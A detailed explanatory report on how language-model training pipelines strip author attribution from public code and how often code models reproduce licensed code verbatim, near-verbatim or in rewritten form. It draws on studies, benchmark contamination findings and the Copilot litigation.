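# Loss of attribution when language models learn from publicly shared code and rewrite it

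## How authors of public code are credited, and where training drops the credit

Open-source software is software whose authors publish the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, and allow other people to use, change and share it. Most of it is free of charge. In return, authors usually ask for attribution, which means that anyone who passes the code on should name the author and, where the licence requires it, include the copyright notice and the licence text. Much of this sharing happens on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service that hosts more open-source projects than any other.

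Large language models learn to program from the same public code. Developers train a model on a huge body of text to predict how text continues, and a model trained on code can then write code on request. That code may be new or may match a function somebody published years ago, but either way it normally comes without an author's name.

### Where a repository keeps the name

A repository is a project's folder of files together with the history of changes to them, which most projects keep with a program called Git. The author's name can appear in three places.

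The most visible form of credit is a file called LICENSE in the top folder, which opens with a copyright line followed by the terms. The Go programming language project reuses a library by Marijn Haverbeke, a programmer and textbook author, and credits him as intended by beginning its *MIT License* file for the library with the year 2017, his name and his e-mail address.

The author's name can also appear in a header, a comment at the top of a source file. Some projects put the whole licence there. Others, including one Google-hosted repository, keep the full text in one central file and put only a short tag with the licence's standard name in each source file.

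The commit history is the third place where authors are credited. A commit records one change, along with the time, the author, a message, and references to the previous commit and to the state of the folder (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025, *Cracks in The Stack*). Git also gives each version of a file an identifier computed from the file's contents alone, so the identifier doesn't show who wrote the file. To find that out, one has to go back to the commit that created that version.

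A person who copies a single file from a repository gets the header, if there is one, but not the LICENSE file or the commit history. Training pipelines also mostly work on single files.

### Permissive licences require the notice too

In *The (Ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023) broadly divide open-source licences into permissive and copyleft. Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache let people use, modify and distribute the software for any purpose without sharing their own work. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes the software or a work derived from it to release it under the same licence.

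A permissive licence can still set conditions. The *MIT License*, as published in SPDX's standard list of licences, grants very wide permission on one condition, that the copyright and permission notices appear "in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". GitHub offers a menu of thirteen licences when a user creates a repository. According to the *Class Action Complaint* that programmers brought in November 2022 over GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, two of the thirteen give up the author's rights altogether and the other eleven all require attribution, the copyright notice and the licence text. MIT and the GPL have similar requirements for credit, though they differ in what they require of the rest of the program.

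*Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals ruling that rejected one of the claims programmers brought over Copilot, describes attribution as one of the most common conditions of open-source licences.

Many authors choose no licence. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories to build *The Stack*, a large public dataset of source code, and detected no licence in about 82% of them. The most common licences were MIT (9.6%) and Apache 2.0 (2.7%). Code without a licence is not released for general use, because copyright law reserves all rights to the author by default (Jahanshahi and Mockus).

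### One function on its way through training

Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript* has an exercise called `isEven`, which asks for a function that tells whether a number is even. His solution is deliberately roundabout. It returns true for 0 and false for 1, makes negative numbers positive, and otherwise calls itself on the number minus two. Readers may use the book's code under the MIT license, which requires copies to include its notice. According to the complaint, Codex, the 2021 OpenAI model that Copilot was first built on, completed the opening line `function isEven(n) {` with this solution almost word for word, without the notice.

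OpenAI never published Codex's training data, so the exact route that `isEven` took is unknown. The rest of this section traces the function through pipelines that other developers have documented. These are mostly open projects, and commercial laboratories may do some steps differently.

An author's name may already be missing from code when it is collected for training. According to the complaint, public repositories hold many copies of Haverbeke's code because people working through the book store their answers on GitHub. A learner who pastes the solution into a practice folder has little reason to add a notice, and if the learner's repository has a LICENSE file, the name in it will be the learner's. This kind of loss predates language models. *Stack Overflow* (2017), a study of whether that question-and-answer site helps code lose its licence, started from 399 apps containing 79,222 files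 that resembled other files but carried different licences.

For *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) took GitHub code from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, and extracted only the latest commit of each repository's main branch, leaving out the rest of the history. They then ran a licence detector over files such as LICENSE and README and attached the result, for instance "MIT", to every file in the same part of the repository. A later filter kept plain-text files only if their names contained "requirement" or matched a short list that included "readme", "notes" and "todo" but not LICENSE. The licence was used to sort files into usable and unusable, but the copyright line that it required people to keep did not stay with the code.

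Some developers do train on commits. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a dataset of commits with their messages and repository metadata, but its model trains on them only in a later phase, after a first phase on individual files and web pages.

Developers then remove duplicates, because repeated text wastes training and harms the resulting model. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, found that nearly 75% of their files were exact copies. From each group they kept the copy with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", and the latest commit date. Popularity is a reasonable guide to quality but a poor one to authorship. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that, for files that occur in more than one project, the origin recorded in The Stack v2 differed from the earliest known one in 67% of cases.

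Removing near-duplicates can also drop the notice, because one copy may have it and another not. Lozhkov and colleagues cut each file into overlapping runs of five tokens (here roughly words) and treat two files as duplicates if at least 70% of the runs found in either file are in both. If a file has *c* runs of code and its header adds *n* more, its similarity to a copy without the header is about *c* / (*c* + *n*), which reaches 0.7 once *c* is at least 2.3 times *n*. The MIT text is about 170 words long, so the two copies count as duplicates when the code runs to some 400 words or more. Only one is kept, chosen by stars and forks. `isEven` has only about forty runs, so a file with the full notice and a file without it would have a similarity of about 0.2, and both would stay in the data.

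Renaming variables can also get copied code past the filter. *SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) examined functions, methods and classes whose structure recurs more than a hundred times in a sample of 100,000 Python and JavaScript files. About 73% of them differed from one another in names or values, and 88% of those fell below the 0.7 threshold when compared with every other member of their group. Most were boilerplate, so these figures don't measure how much authored code gets past the filter. But they mean that a dozen learners' versions of `isEven` with different variable names could all remain, each without Haverbeke's name.

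Cleaning then deliberately removes credit. Huang and colleagues found that more than 15% of their code files began with a copyright notice, and they deleted these notices, which they considered repetitive and irrelevant to coding. This is understandable, since a model learns little from seeing the same notice again and again. *Steel-LLM* (2025) also lists ready-made operators from a data-cleaning toolkit that strip copyright notices, e-mail addresses and links from code files. Lozhkov and colleagues mask names and e-mail addresses in source code to protect privacy, which could also hide the author's name in a file header.

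A newer method replaces the code itself. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) filtered about 41 million Python samples down to 24 million and had a language model rewrite them. One pass enforced a style guide, including more descriptive variable names, and another made each sample self-contained and its algorithm more efficient. Further training on the result raised a model's score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, by 17 points compared with training on a filtered but unrewritten dataset. A gain that large gives other developers good reason to copy the method. A model trained this way learns from an author's work but not from the original text, so comparing its output with the original repository will tend to miss the connection.

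What remains goes to the model as a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. There is no separate field for the author, and a copyright line, if it has survived, is made of tokens like any other text. Lozhkov and colleagues put the repository's name and the file paths in front of the code, but only half the time, so that the model also learns to work without them. For `isEven`, the repository name would be that of whichever repository supplied the surviving copy.

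During training the model predicts each next token, and a procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right token more likely. In the simplest form one step is

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, η for the size of the step, and ℓ(xᵢ, θ) for the prediction error on example xᵢ. The procedure averages the corrections from a batch of B examples and adds the average to the same parameters that every other batch has changed. The index *i* disappears in the sum. Afterwards no parameter belongs to Haverbeke's file, and nothing in the model lists the examples that shaped a given parameter. The largest model of Lozhkov and colleagues has 15 billion parameters and trained on more than 900 billion distinct tokens.

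Given the prompt `function isEven(n) {`, the model generates one likely token after another. If the training data contained many copies of the exercise, Haverbeke's solution is a likely continuation. Codex also added the book's test lines, including one that ends in two question marks where the reader is meant to fill in the answer. The model would add a copyright notice only if that were also a likely continuation, and in most copies no notice follows the function.

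A model can produce a notice, but it does so the same way it produces code, by likelihood. Al-Kaswan and Izadi cite a case that developers had circulated on social media, in which Copilot generated copyrighted code with the wrong author and the wrong licence. Because a generated name is a prediction of which names tend to appear in that position, it is not evidence of where the code came from.

### Why a search tool can give a link

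A code search engine uses the same public files without losing track of where code came from. It builds an index that lists, for each word or pattern, the identifiers of the files that contain it. A search for `isEven` returns a list of these identifiers, which the engine turns into links, so crediting the source takes almost no extra work.

Training datasets also record where their code came from. Pennino and colleagues note that recent ones are mostly tables of file identifiers with repository, path and licence, from which users download the contents themselves. *Common Corpus* (2025), an openly licensed collection, links all its code directly to the original on GitHub. Provenance is therefore not completely lost until training. Anyone who still has the dataset can look up an output in it, and *StarCoder* (2023), the predecessor of StarCoder 2, came with a search tool, separate from the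 model, that does so. The tool quickly checks whether an output may occur in the training data, then searches an index of that data for the source. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), which documents the project behind these models, describes an earlier version of the tool that returned likely matches "with full attribution".

A coding assistant that searches the web while it works can link to the pages it has fetched, but not to the files its model learned from in training.

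### Four kinds of output, and what each owes

How much credit is due depends on how close the output is to the original. Research on code clones (identical or similar pieces of code) has a standard scale for measuring this closeness. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, distinguish four types. Type I clones are identical except for spacing, layout and comments. In Type II, names, values and data types may also differ, and in Type III, statements may also be changed, added or removed. Type IV clones perform the same computation through different code. The outputs that matter for attribution correspond to these types, though not one to one.

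| Output | What it looks like for `isEven` | Clone type |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the text | Codex's answer: the same function with different line breaks | I |
| Copy with renamed variables or small edits | The last line becomes `else return checkEven(num - 2);`, perhaps with a new line that rejects fractions | II if only names, values or data types change, otherwise III |
| Different code with the same behaviour | `return n % 2 === 0;`, which tests the remainder after division by two | IV |
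| The bare idea | A function that tests for multiples of three by repeatedly subtracting three | None, as the types compare code with code |

The MIT licence's condition covers copies and substantial portions of the code, whatever tool produced them. One can dispute whether this function is substantial enough. LWN, a news site for free-software developers, doubted that a slow and buggy `isEven` contains enough creative expression for copyright to protect it at all. That is a fair objection to this example, but it would not apply to a parser of several hundred lines.

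A copy with renamed variables or other light edits still needs the notice, because the MIT licence's notice condition applies to modification as well as to the other uses it permits. For Type III clones, whether the notice is still needed is a matter of degree, because someone can keep editing until none of the original expression is left, and the licence sets no threshold. Experts also disagree about where similarity ends. Roy and Cordy mention an experiment in which three experts disagreed over more than 60% of the clones that software had detected.

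Attribution is hardest to settle when a model's code behaves like the original but is written differently. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so a programmer who writes the remainder test without having seen Haverbeke's solution owes Haverbeke nothing. Roy and Cordy call code with the same behaviour but different text Type IV clones, and say that these need not come from copying. But a model may well have seen the original, and it is hard to tell from the output whether the model reproduced that solution or solved the problem independently. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by checking whether a similar model that did not train on the function produces the same behaviour. No licence text currently settles whether such output must carry the notice.

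The remainder test also shows that an output's place on the scale depends on the source it is compared with. Copilot gave exactly this line for `isEven`, and the complaint traces it to another textbook, *Mastering JS* by Valeri Karpov. The line is a Type IV clone of Haverbeke's function but a textual copy of Karpov's. Most JavaScript programmers would also write it on their own, so the match with Karpov is weak evidence of copying.

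Credit for an idea reused without its code depends on custom alone. Programmers name the inventor of an algorithm in a comment or thank another project in the README, and researchers cite their sources. They do this because their colleagues expect it and they want the same treatment, but an author who is left out cannot appeal to a licence. *Attributing and Referencing (Research) Software* (2019), a set of recommendations from the French research institute Inria, supports the custom with Software Heritage's permanent identifiers, which let papers cite an exact version of a program.

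Training data also loses customary credit. Lozhkov and colleagues removed the bibliographies from scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv, and the preambles, where many authors put their title and names. They also replaced usernames in GitHub and Stack Overflow discussions with numbered placeholders, so a model can learn a solution from a thread but not who proposed it.

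## Word-for-word and near-verbatim copies of code

When a model reproduces a substantial piece of someone's code token for token, the output is plainly a copy, and both the MIT licence and the GPL require a notice with it. How often this happens depends mainly on how many times the code occurred in the training data, how large the model is and how much of the original the prompt contains.

### Why models memorize text

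To reproduce a passage exactly, a model has to get every token right. Suppose it samples each token from its predicted probabilities and gives the original token a probability of 90% at each of fifty steps. It will reproduce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. At 99% per token, it will succeed about three times in five. Long exact copies therefore come from text that the model can predict almost with certainty.

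Text usually becomes that predictable through repetition. Each copy of a passage in the training data adjusts the model toward the same next tokens, and the adjustments add up. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), the share of text memorized grew log-linearly with the number of copies, so each tenfold increase in copies added about the same number of percentage points. In a replication on other model families, the effect of model size held up cleanly, but the effect of duplicates was less regular. According to the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a few copies can be enough for memorization, so removing duplicates reduces it without eliminating it.

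Larger models memorize more, presumably because they have more parameters to fit the details of individual passages. The survey reports that a tenfold increase in size raised the share of text memorized by 19 percentage points. GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, had memorized 40% of the test passages, while OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 6% at the same size. GPT-2 had trained on a different collection of text, so its 6% is a rough baseline that reflects good guesses and any text the two collections shared.

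The more of the original code a prompt contains, the fewer plausible continuations there are. Hundreds of functions could begin with `function isEven(n) {`, but if the prompt also contains the first two lines of Haverbeke's roundabout solution, little besides the rest of his solution fits.

### Measuring how close a copy is

Researchers measure textual closeness in several ways, which can give very different results for the same code. Haverbeke's `isEven` has 49 tokens, counting names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks, and its variable `n` occurs six times. If a model reproduced the function perfectly except for calling the variable `num`, six of the 49 tokens would differ.

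| Measure | What it computes | `isEven` with `n` renamed to `num` |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the two texts are identical | No match |
| Edit similarity | 1 minus the edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other) divided by the original's length | 1 − 6/49 = 0.88 |
| BLEU | The average share of the output's runs of one, two, three and four tokens that also occur in the original | 0.66 |
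| 12-gram containment | The share of the output's 12-token windows that also occur in the original | 0% |

BLEU, a metric from machine translation research, takes a geometric mean, here (43/49 · 36/48 · 29/47 · 22/46)^¼ ≈ 0.66, and lowers the score of outputs shorter than the original. Meeus and colleagues treat a BLEU score of 0.75 or more as near-verbatim, a threshold they took from earlier work on memorization. The renamed `isEven` falls below that threshold, although a programmer who saw the two versions side by side would call it a near-verbatim copy.

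Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, use containment to compare whole projects. If G₁₂ is the collection of 12-token windows in the generated code and R₁₂ the collection in the original, then

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

A generated file of 211 tokens has 200 overlapping 12-token windows. If 120 of them occur in the original project, containment is 120/200, or 60%. Those 120 windows could come from one copied stretch of 131 tokens or from several shorter ones. The denominator counts only the generated code's windows, so a model that copies one small file from a huge project and writes nothing else scores 100%.

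Containment is very sensitive to small edits, because a single changed token changes up to twelve windows. In the renamed `isEven`, every run of twelve consecutive tokens includes the new name, so the score falls to zero. A high value on any of these measures is good evidence that text matches, but a low value is weak evidence that the code is independent.

### The first measurements, 2021 to 2023

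During an internal trial in which nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work, GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 Python suggestions for passages of at least 60 "words" that also appeared in the training data. Punctuation marks count as words here, so 60 words is about six lines of code. Only 473 suggestions, about 0.1%, contained such a passage.

A GitHub researcher then sorted the 473 suggestions by hand. Removing near-repeats left 185. Of these, 144 were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code that nearly everybody writes the same way. The researcher counted the remaining 41 as recitations, or one for every ten weeks an employee used Copilot for Python (95% confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks).

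Many people had already copied the recited passages. Each of the 41 occurred in at least ten files, and 35 occurred in more than a hundred. In one case Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GNU General Public License, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Most recitations came at the top of a nearly empty file. Copying is less likely when the context contains a lot of the user's own code, and more likely when it contains a long passage from the original.

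The rate depends heavily on the threshold. `isEven`, with its 49 tokens, would not have passed the filter on its own. For shorter matches, the Copilot FAQ, quoted in 2022 by the developer news site DevClass, said that about 1% of the time a suggestion may contain a snippet of more than roughly 150 characters that matches the training set. That is ten times the share that passed the 60-word filter. GitHub published its list of matches so that others could sort them differently, which was sensible because the reduction from 185 to 41 depends on one person's judgment of what counts as a quotation.

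DevClass reported a complaint about Copilot by Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University. Davis wrote CSparse, a library for sparse matrices (tables of numbers that are mostly zeros), and publishes it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. When he typed the comment "sparse matrix transpose" into a C++ file, Copilot's first suggestion closely matched his own code, including the comments. Another developer got similar results, so the match was not just a result of Copilot using Davis's own files as context. In a post quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, Davis added that the variable names and helper functions were the same. He also reported that a comment asking for the transpose "in the style of Tim Davis" returned his code without a licence or copyright line.

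Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, replied that the suggested code was "similar, but different" from Davis's. Both men may have been right, since a near-verbatim copy does differ from its original and the LGPL applies to modified copies too. Two programmers who implement the same textbook method could well write the same loops, but they would be unlikely to word their comments identically. The case shows that a model can connect an author's name with the author's code and still omit the name from its output, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

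In *CodeIPPrompt*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023) systematically tested ten models for code copying. They collected about four million licensed repositories from GitHub, extracted 179,000 function signatures with their accompanying comments, and used these as prompts. They compared each answer with the source of its prompt, using two plagiarism detectors that have served as expert evidence in lawsuits. A score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, counted as potential plagiarism. To set this threshold, they had nine experienced programmers judge 200 pairs of programs each. At 0.5, the scores matched the programmers' judgments with precision and recall both above 0.9.

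Over 50 generations, the probability of at least one score above 0.5 was 61% for GPT-4, 64% for Copilot and 75% for Codex, and it reached 99% for several small open models. The probability for a single generation is much lower, since a 2% chance each time is enough to produce 64% over fifty (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). Yu and colleagues also kept the best of ten attempts for each prompt, so the rate for a single answer is probably lower still. A signature with a descriptive comment often leaves only a few sensible ways to write the function, so some of the matches must be coincidence.

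Another experiment in *CodeIPPrompt* better separates copying from coincidence. Yu and colleagues took prompts from the training data of each open model family, removed the code that the datasets shared, and measured how often each model's similarity score exceeded 0.5 at least once in five generations. For CodeGen-350M, a small Salesforce model, the probability was 94% on prompts from its own training data, but only 34% and 28% on prompts from the data of two other families. Coincidental resemblance explains roughly the lower figures, but the gap of about 60 points is hard to explain without memorization.

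Yu and colleagues found no effect of prompt length and no clear effect of model size, which seems to contradict the research on ordinary text. But their prompts averaged only 13 tokens, too few to contain much of the original. Several of their models already scored close to 100%, so greater size could hardly have raised their scores.

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) found both effects in a test designed to detect them, reported in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*. They cut random 150-token passages from Python files that had at least five duplicates on GitHub. They gave the first 100 tokens of each passage to a CodeGen model with about 2.8 billion parameters, then drew 1,000 samples from the passages whose last 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly. They then asked a range of models for the same endings, but supplied only the 50 tokens immediately before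 each one.

With half as much original text in the prompt, the model that had produced all 1,000 endings reproduced only 30% of them. Within the same family of models, which had extra training on Python, exact matches rose with size, from 10% at about 350 million parameters to 38% at 7 billion and 47% at 16 billion. A sister model with 16 billion parameters but no extra Python training reproduced 30%. Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that the Python versions may have trained on the same file three times, which could explain their higher rate.

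The 47% is a share of passages that the researchers selected because a related model could already reproduce them, so it does not mean that the model had memorized nearly half its training data. In one comparison of thirteen models, 40% of these passages were not reproduced by any model. The test does establish that data is more at risk of being copied than program logic. The largest model reproduced 69% of the samples that consisted of dictionaries and similar data, against 44% of those that contained logic. A model can't work out a table of arbitrary values from context, so it either remembers the table or gets it wrong.

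Al-Kaswan and colleagues also suggest why removing duplicates helped less than they expected. Developers often look for duplicates by comparing whole files, but the same passage can recur in thousands of files that differ elsewhere. Licence headers are one example, and a popular function that people paste into their own projects would be another.

### Whole projects from memory

The early tests asked for a function or a few lines. Coding agents can now build complete programs, and Ding and colleagues tested how much of an existing program the agents reproduce. The researchers based 186 tasks on real GitHub projects with a median of about 7,400 lines of code. In each task, an agent received a written specification and an empty folder and had to produce a working project that passed hidden tests. It had no network access, so it could not download the original.

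| Model | Highest containment in any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Success rate on tasks above 50%, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 | Not compared |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 | Not compared |
| Eight other models | 11% to 33% | 0 | 0 | Not compared |

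For the top three models in the table, more than half of the 12-token windows matched the original in 13% to 16% of projects. The specification cannot explain this, because the bottom eight models worked from the same documents and none had more than 33% of windows match on any task. That limit roughly indicates how much overlap shared function names and standard idioms can produce.

High overlap did little to raise success rates. The groups above 50% contain only 24 to 30 tasks, so chance alone could easily produce differences of nine or ten points, and none of the three differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. Ding and colleagues conclude that substantial overlap is far from guaranteeing success. One possible reason is that they wrote the specifications and tests afresh, so code recalled from the original project may still need adapting. Models can also do well without copying.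 GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61% of the tasks with no more than 14% containment on any task.

The large gap between models is harder to explain. Differences in size, repeated exposure to the same code and training against recitation could all contribute. The developer alone does not account for it, since Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded 33% while the later Opus 4.8 exceeded 50% on 24 tasks.

These results differ from GitHub's 2021 conclusion that Copilot mostly quoted code "that everybody quotes". A snippet that occurs in hundreds of files may have lost its attribution before any model was trained on it. The projects that Ding and colleagues used are respectable but mostly not famous, with a median of 776 stars and 754 commits. Each has a known repository whose history names the people who wrote it, so when a model reproduces most of such a project, there is a particular person or group to credit.

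Models still seem to copy more code verbatim from older, more popular tools. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild scientific software without internet access, and measured how much of the agents' code lay in runs of at least 25 tokens that exactly matched the original. Claude Opus 5, given only the paper's abstract, reached an average of 6.3% for ProteinMPNN, a widely copied protein-design tool from 2022. For RFdiffusion3, released in September 2025, no attempt exceeded 0.3%. The test doesn't show whether the newer tool's age or its smaller number of copies explains the difference. Opus 5's versions of ProteinMPNN performed about as well as the released tool on the main score, although more than 90% of their text did not match.

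### Bug fixes that models knew by heart

Memorized code also caused OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified, one of the field's main benchmarks, which it had helped create in 2024. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug description and has to change the project's code so that the tests pass. The people who originally fixed these bugs published their patches on GitHub, and the benchmark uses them as reference solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

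OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty and that models had learned some of the answers. To check for memorized answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over as many as 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand. All three models reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the problem description for certain tasks.

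Some of the examples are stronger evidence of copying than others. GPT-5.2 produced the exact change to Django, a web framework, that makes a login function stop early if the username or password is missing. The bug report leaves little room for any other fix, so a good programmer might write the same line. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, which a programmer would be much less likely to write independently. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, returned the correct fix with the right line numbers.

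GPT-5 had the reference solutions while it questioned the models, although in the strong cases another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. OpenAI gave examples but no overall rate. People discuss and republish SWE-bench problems unusually widely, so models can probably reproduce these fixes more easily than an average patch. OpenAI found less contamination in the newer SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete patch verbatim.

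Someone who fixes two lines in a large project seldom adds their name to the file, so the commit history is usually the only record of who made the fix. A model that memorizes the fix and reproduces it without the commit information leaves out that credit.

### From test results to ordinary use

Giving a model the opening of the original code can make it reproduce far more than it does in normal work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured reproduction in both settings on the same models. They gave each model the first 40% of a block of changed lines from a real project and asked it to continue. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 19.2% of the blocks near-verbatim, with a similarity of at least 0.9. The rate was 15.1% for Fable 5, 14.1% for Opus 5 and 4.9% for Opus 4.8. Three GPT models scored between 1.2% and 1.7%. Opus 5 declined to reproduce source text in about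 a third of the cases, and its rate covers only those it answered.

Cuadron and Gupta then looked at the code that the agents wrote from a description of the change instead of its opening lines. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of these changes were near-verbatim, even with a looser threshold of 0.8. Opus 5.5 had completed 27 blocks exactly in the continuation test, but its own solutions to the same requests contained only 20% of the original lines on average.

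Which figure applies depends on the request. Pasting half a function from a known library and asking for the rest is close to the continuation test. Most requests to an agent probably describe a feature in plain words, which is closer to the ordinary runs. Davis's complaint shows that a short comment can be enough to elicit copied code, but CSparse is a well-known library and his prompt named a standard operation in it.

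Any measured copying rate includes some code that was not copied. Programs are full of imports, argument checks and loops that programmers write in nearly the same way, and a good model will produce them without having seen a particular file. In Cuadron and Gupta's continuation test, the GPT models' rates were about the same as for code from the same projects that was newer than their training data, which they cannot have memorized. Meeus and colleagues put near-verbatim memorization at 0.3% to 1.0% of functions after allowing for what a similar model produces without exposure to the same data. A raw rate of 1% or 2% may therefore include little real copying, but boilerplate can't explain a rate of 19% or a project with 98% containment.

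Even a low rate of copying produces many copies when many people use a tool. At GitHub's 2021 rate of one recitation every ten weeks per user, a million users would receive about 100,000 recited passages a week. That rate came from a tool that completed lines and functions, and an agent that writes a whole project in one run produces far more code per user. However, many of the recited passages would be ones that hundreds of people had already pasted without credit.

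The copies are also spread very unevenly among authors. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 exceeded 75% containment on 13 of the 186 projects, meaning that most of what it wrote matched the project's own code, and stayed at or below 50% on 156. An average over all 186 would make the copying look modest and evenly spread.

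## The same logic in different code

If a model rebuilds a function in different code, the text comparisons in the previous section will score the result as unrelated to the original, even if it keeps every decision the author made. Meeus and colleagues, at Meta and Imperial College London, looked for such cases by running the code instead of comparing its text. They call the effect functional memorization.

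### Three conditions

Take a function *x* from the training data and the function *y* that a model writes when it gets the opening of *x* as a prompt. Meeus and colleagues count *x* as functionally memorized if three things hold:

1. *y* behaves like *x*, with a functional similarity of at least 0.8.
2. The text of *y* differs from that of *x*, with a BLEU score below 0.75.
3. A reference model, as similar as possible but without training on *x*, gets the same prompt and writes a function whose similarity to *x* is below 0.8.

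Functional similarity is the share of test inputs on which the two functions do the same thing:

S(x, y) = (1/N) · Σₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(y, Iₖ)]

Here I₁ to I_N are the test inputs, and Exec(x, Iₖ) is a record of everything observable when *x* runs on input Iₖ, including the return value, any error, printed text, files written, calls to other services and changes to objects. The bracket equals 1 if the two records match exactly and 0 otherwise.

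Haverbeke's `isEven` shows why the reference model matters. Suppose the ten test inputs are nine small whole numbers and 2.5. The usual remainder test, `n % 2 === 0`, agrees with his function on the whole numbers. On 2.5 it returns false, while his function keeps calling itself until the program runs out of memory for calls. The similarity is 0.9 and the two functions share little text, so the remainder test meets conditions 1 and 2. But nearly any model would write it without having seen Haverbeke's book. The reference model's code would match his function too, so the case would not be counted.

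This kind of control is necessary even when the text matches exactly. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a numbered list of US presidents with their dates of office, which a model can continue correctly from general knowledge. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated that experiment on a small open model. Many of the passages the model had memorized were licence headers, including one that reads "Copyright 2013 the original author or authors", which names no author.

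### Running the test on real training data

The ideal reference model would come from a second training run on the same data with only *x* left out. That costs far too much for a large model, so Meeus and colleagues used models whose developers had published both an earlier and a later version. For Olmo 3, an open model family, the reference was the version at the end of the main training phase, and the target was the version trained further on a collection that included a lot of code. They tested Olmo 3 at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter CrystalCoder, and the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder, which made about two more passes through its Python data than its reference version.

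The researchers extracted functions of 10 to 50 lines from the later phase's data. A small language model then picked out those with meaningful logic that an owner would want to protect, such as pricing formulas, ranking rules or operating thresholds. They told it to reject textbook algorithms and code from programming contests or coursework. Only 7% to 10% of functions passed. They kept 5,000 from each dataset, except for Rust and Go, where they kept all that qualified (2,612 and 3,735).

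Each model received the function's signature (the line with its name and parameters) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but not the docstring, the comment that explains what the function does. The model then wrote its most likely continuation, up to 500 tokens long.

Running the functions was the hardest step, because code from real projects depends on databases, web services and other files. Meeus and colleagues used a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, with one session per function. The agent read the original and designed ten inputs to cover its branches, and was told not to look at the models' versions while doing this. It then built stand-ins for missing dependencies and ran all three functions under identical conditions. A result counted only if the original ran on at least eight inputs, the inputs exercised at least 80% of its lines, and they produced at least two different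 outcomes.

The agents reached a usable result for about 90% of functions (80% in Rust). On one of the Python datasets, the best fixed procedure without an agent did so for 12.8%. Each function took about two minutes in Python and more than four in Rust. When the researchers repeated the scoring with other agents, the scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.79, which is decent agreement, though two agents would disagree about some functions near the threshold.

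Testing two functions on ten inputs can't prove that they are equivalent, and a score of 0.8 allows them to differ on two of the ten. Meeus and colleagues chose that threshold so that an otherwise faithful reproduction would still count despite a small difference, such as raising an error where the original returns zero. They report that the rates change little at stricter thresholds.

### The commission rates of three Bulgarian cities

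Their main example is a Python function that works out a salesperson's commission from a city and a sales volume. The prompt was a single line:

`def calculate_commission_rate(city: str, sales_volume: float) -> float:`

The original function contains these rates:

| Sales volume | Sofia | Varna | Plovdiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 7% | 7.5% | 8% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 8% | 10% | 12% |
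| Above 10,000 | 12% | 13% | 14.5% |

The original function stores each rate next to its threshold and loops through the pairs until it finds the right bracket. The version written by the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 lists only the rates for each city, then uses a chain of `if` and `elif` lines to pick one by position. The BLEU score was 0.26, far below the near-verbatim threshold. But Olmo's version had the same three cities, the same brackets and, according to Meeus and colleagues, the exact rates. For sales of 750 in Varna, both functions return 7.5%. For an unknown city, the original raises an error, while Olmo's version returns zero. The functional similarity was 0.8, just enough to count as functionally similar.

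The reference model wrote a function with New York at 5%, Los Angeles at 3%, Chicago at 2% and Houston at 1%. These percentages are a reasonable guess from the signature alone, but the function's output matched the original's on none of the inputs.

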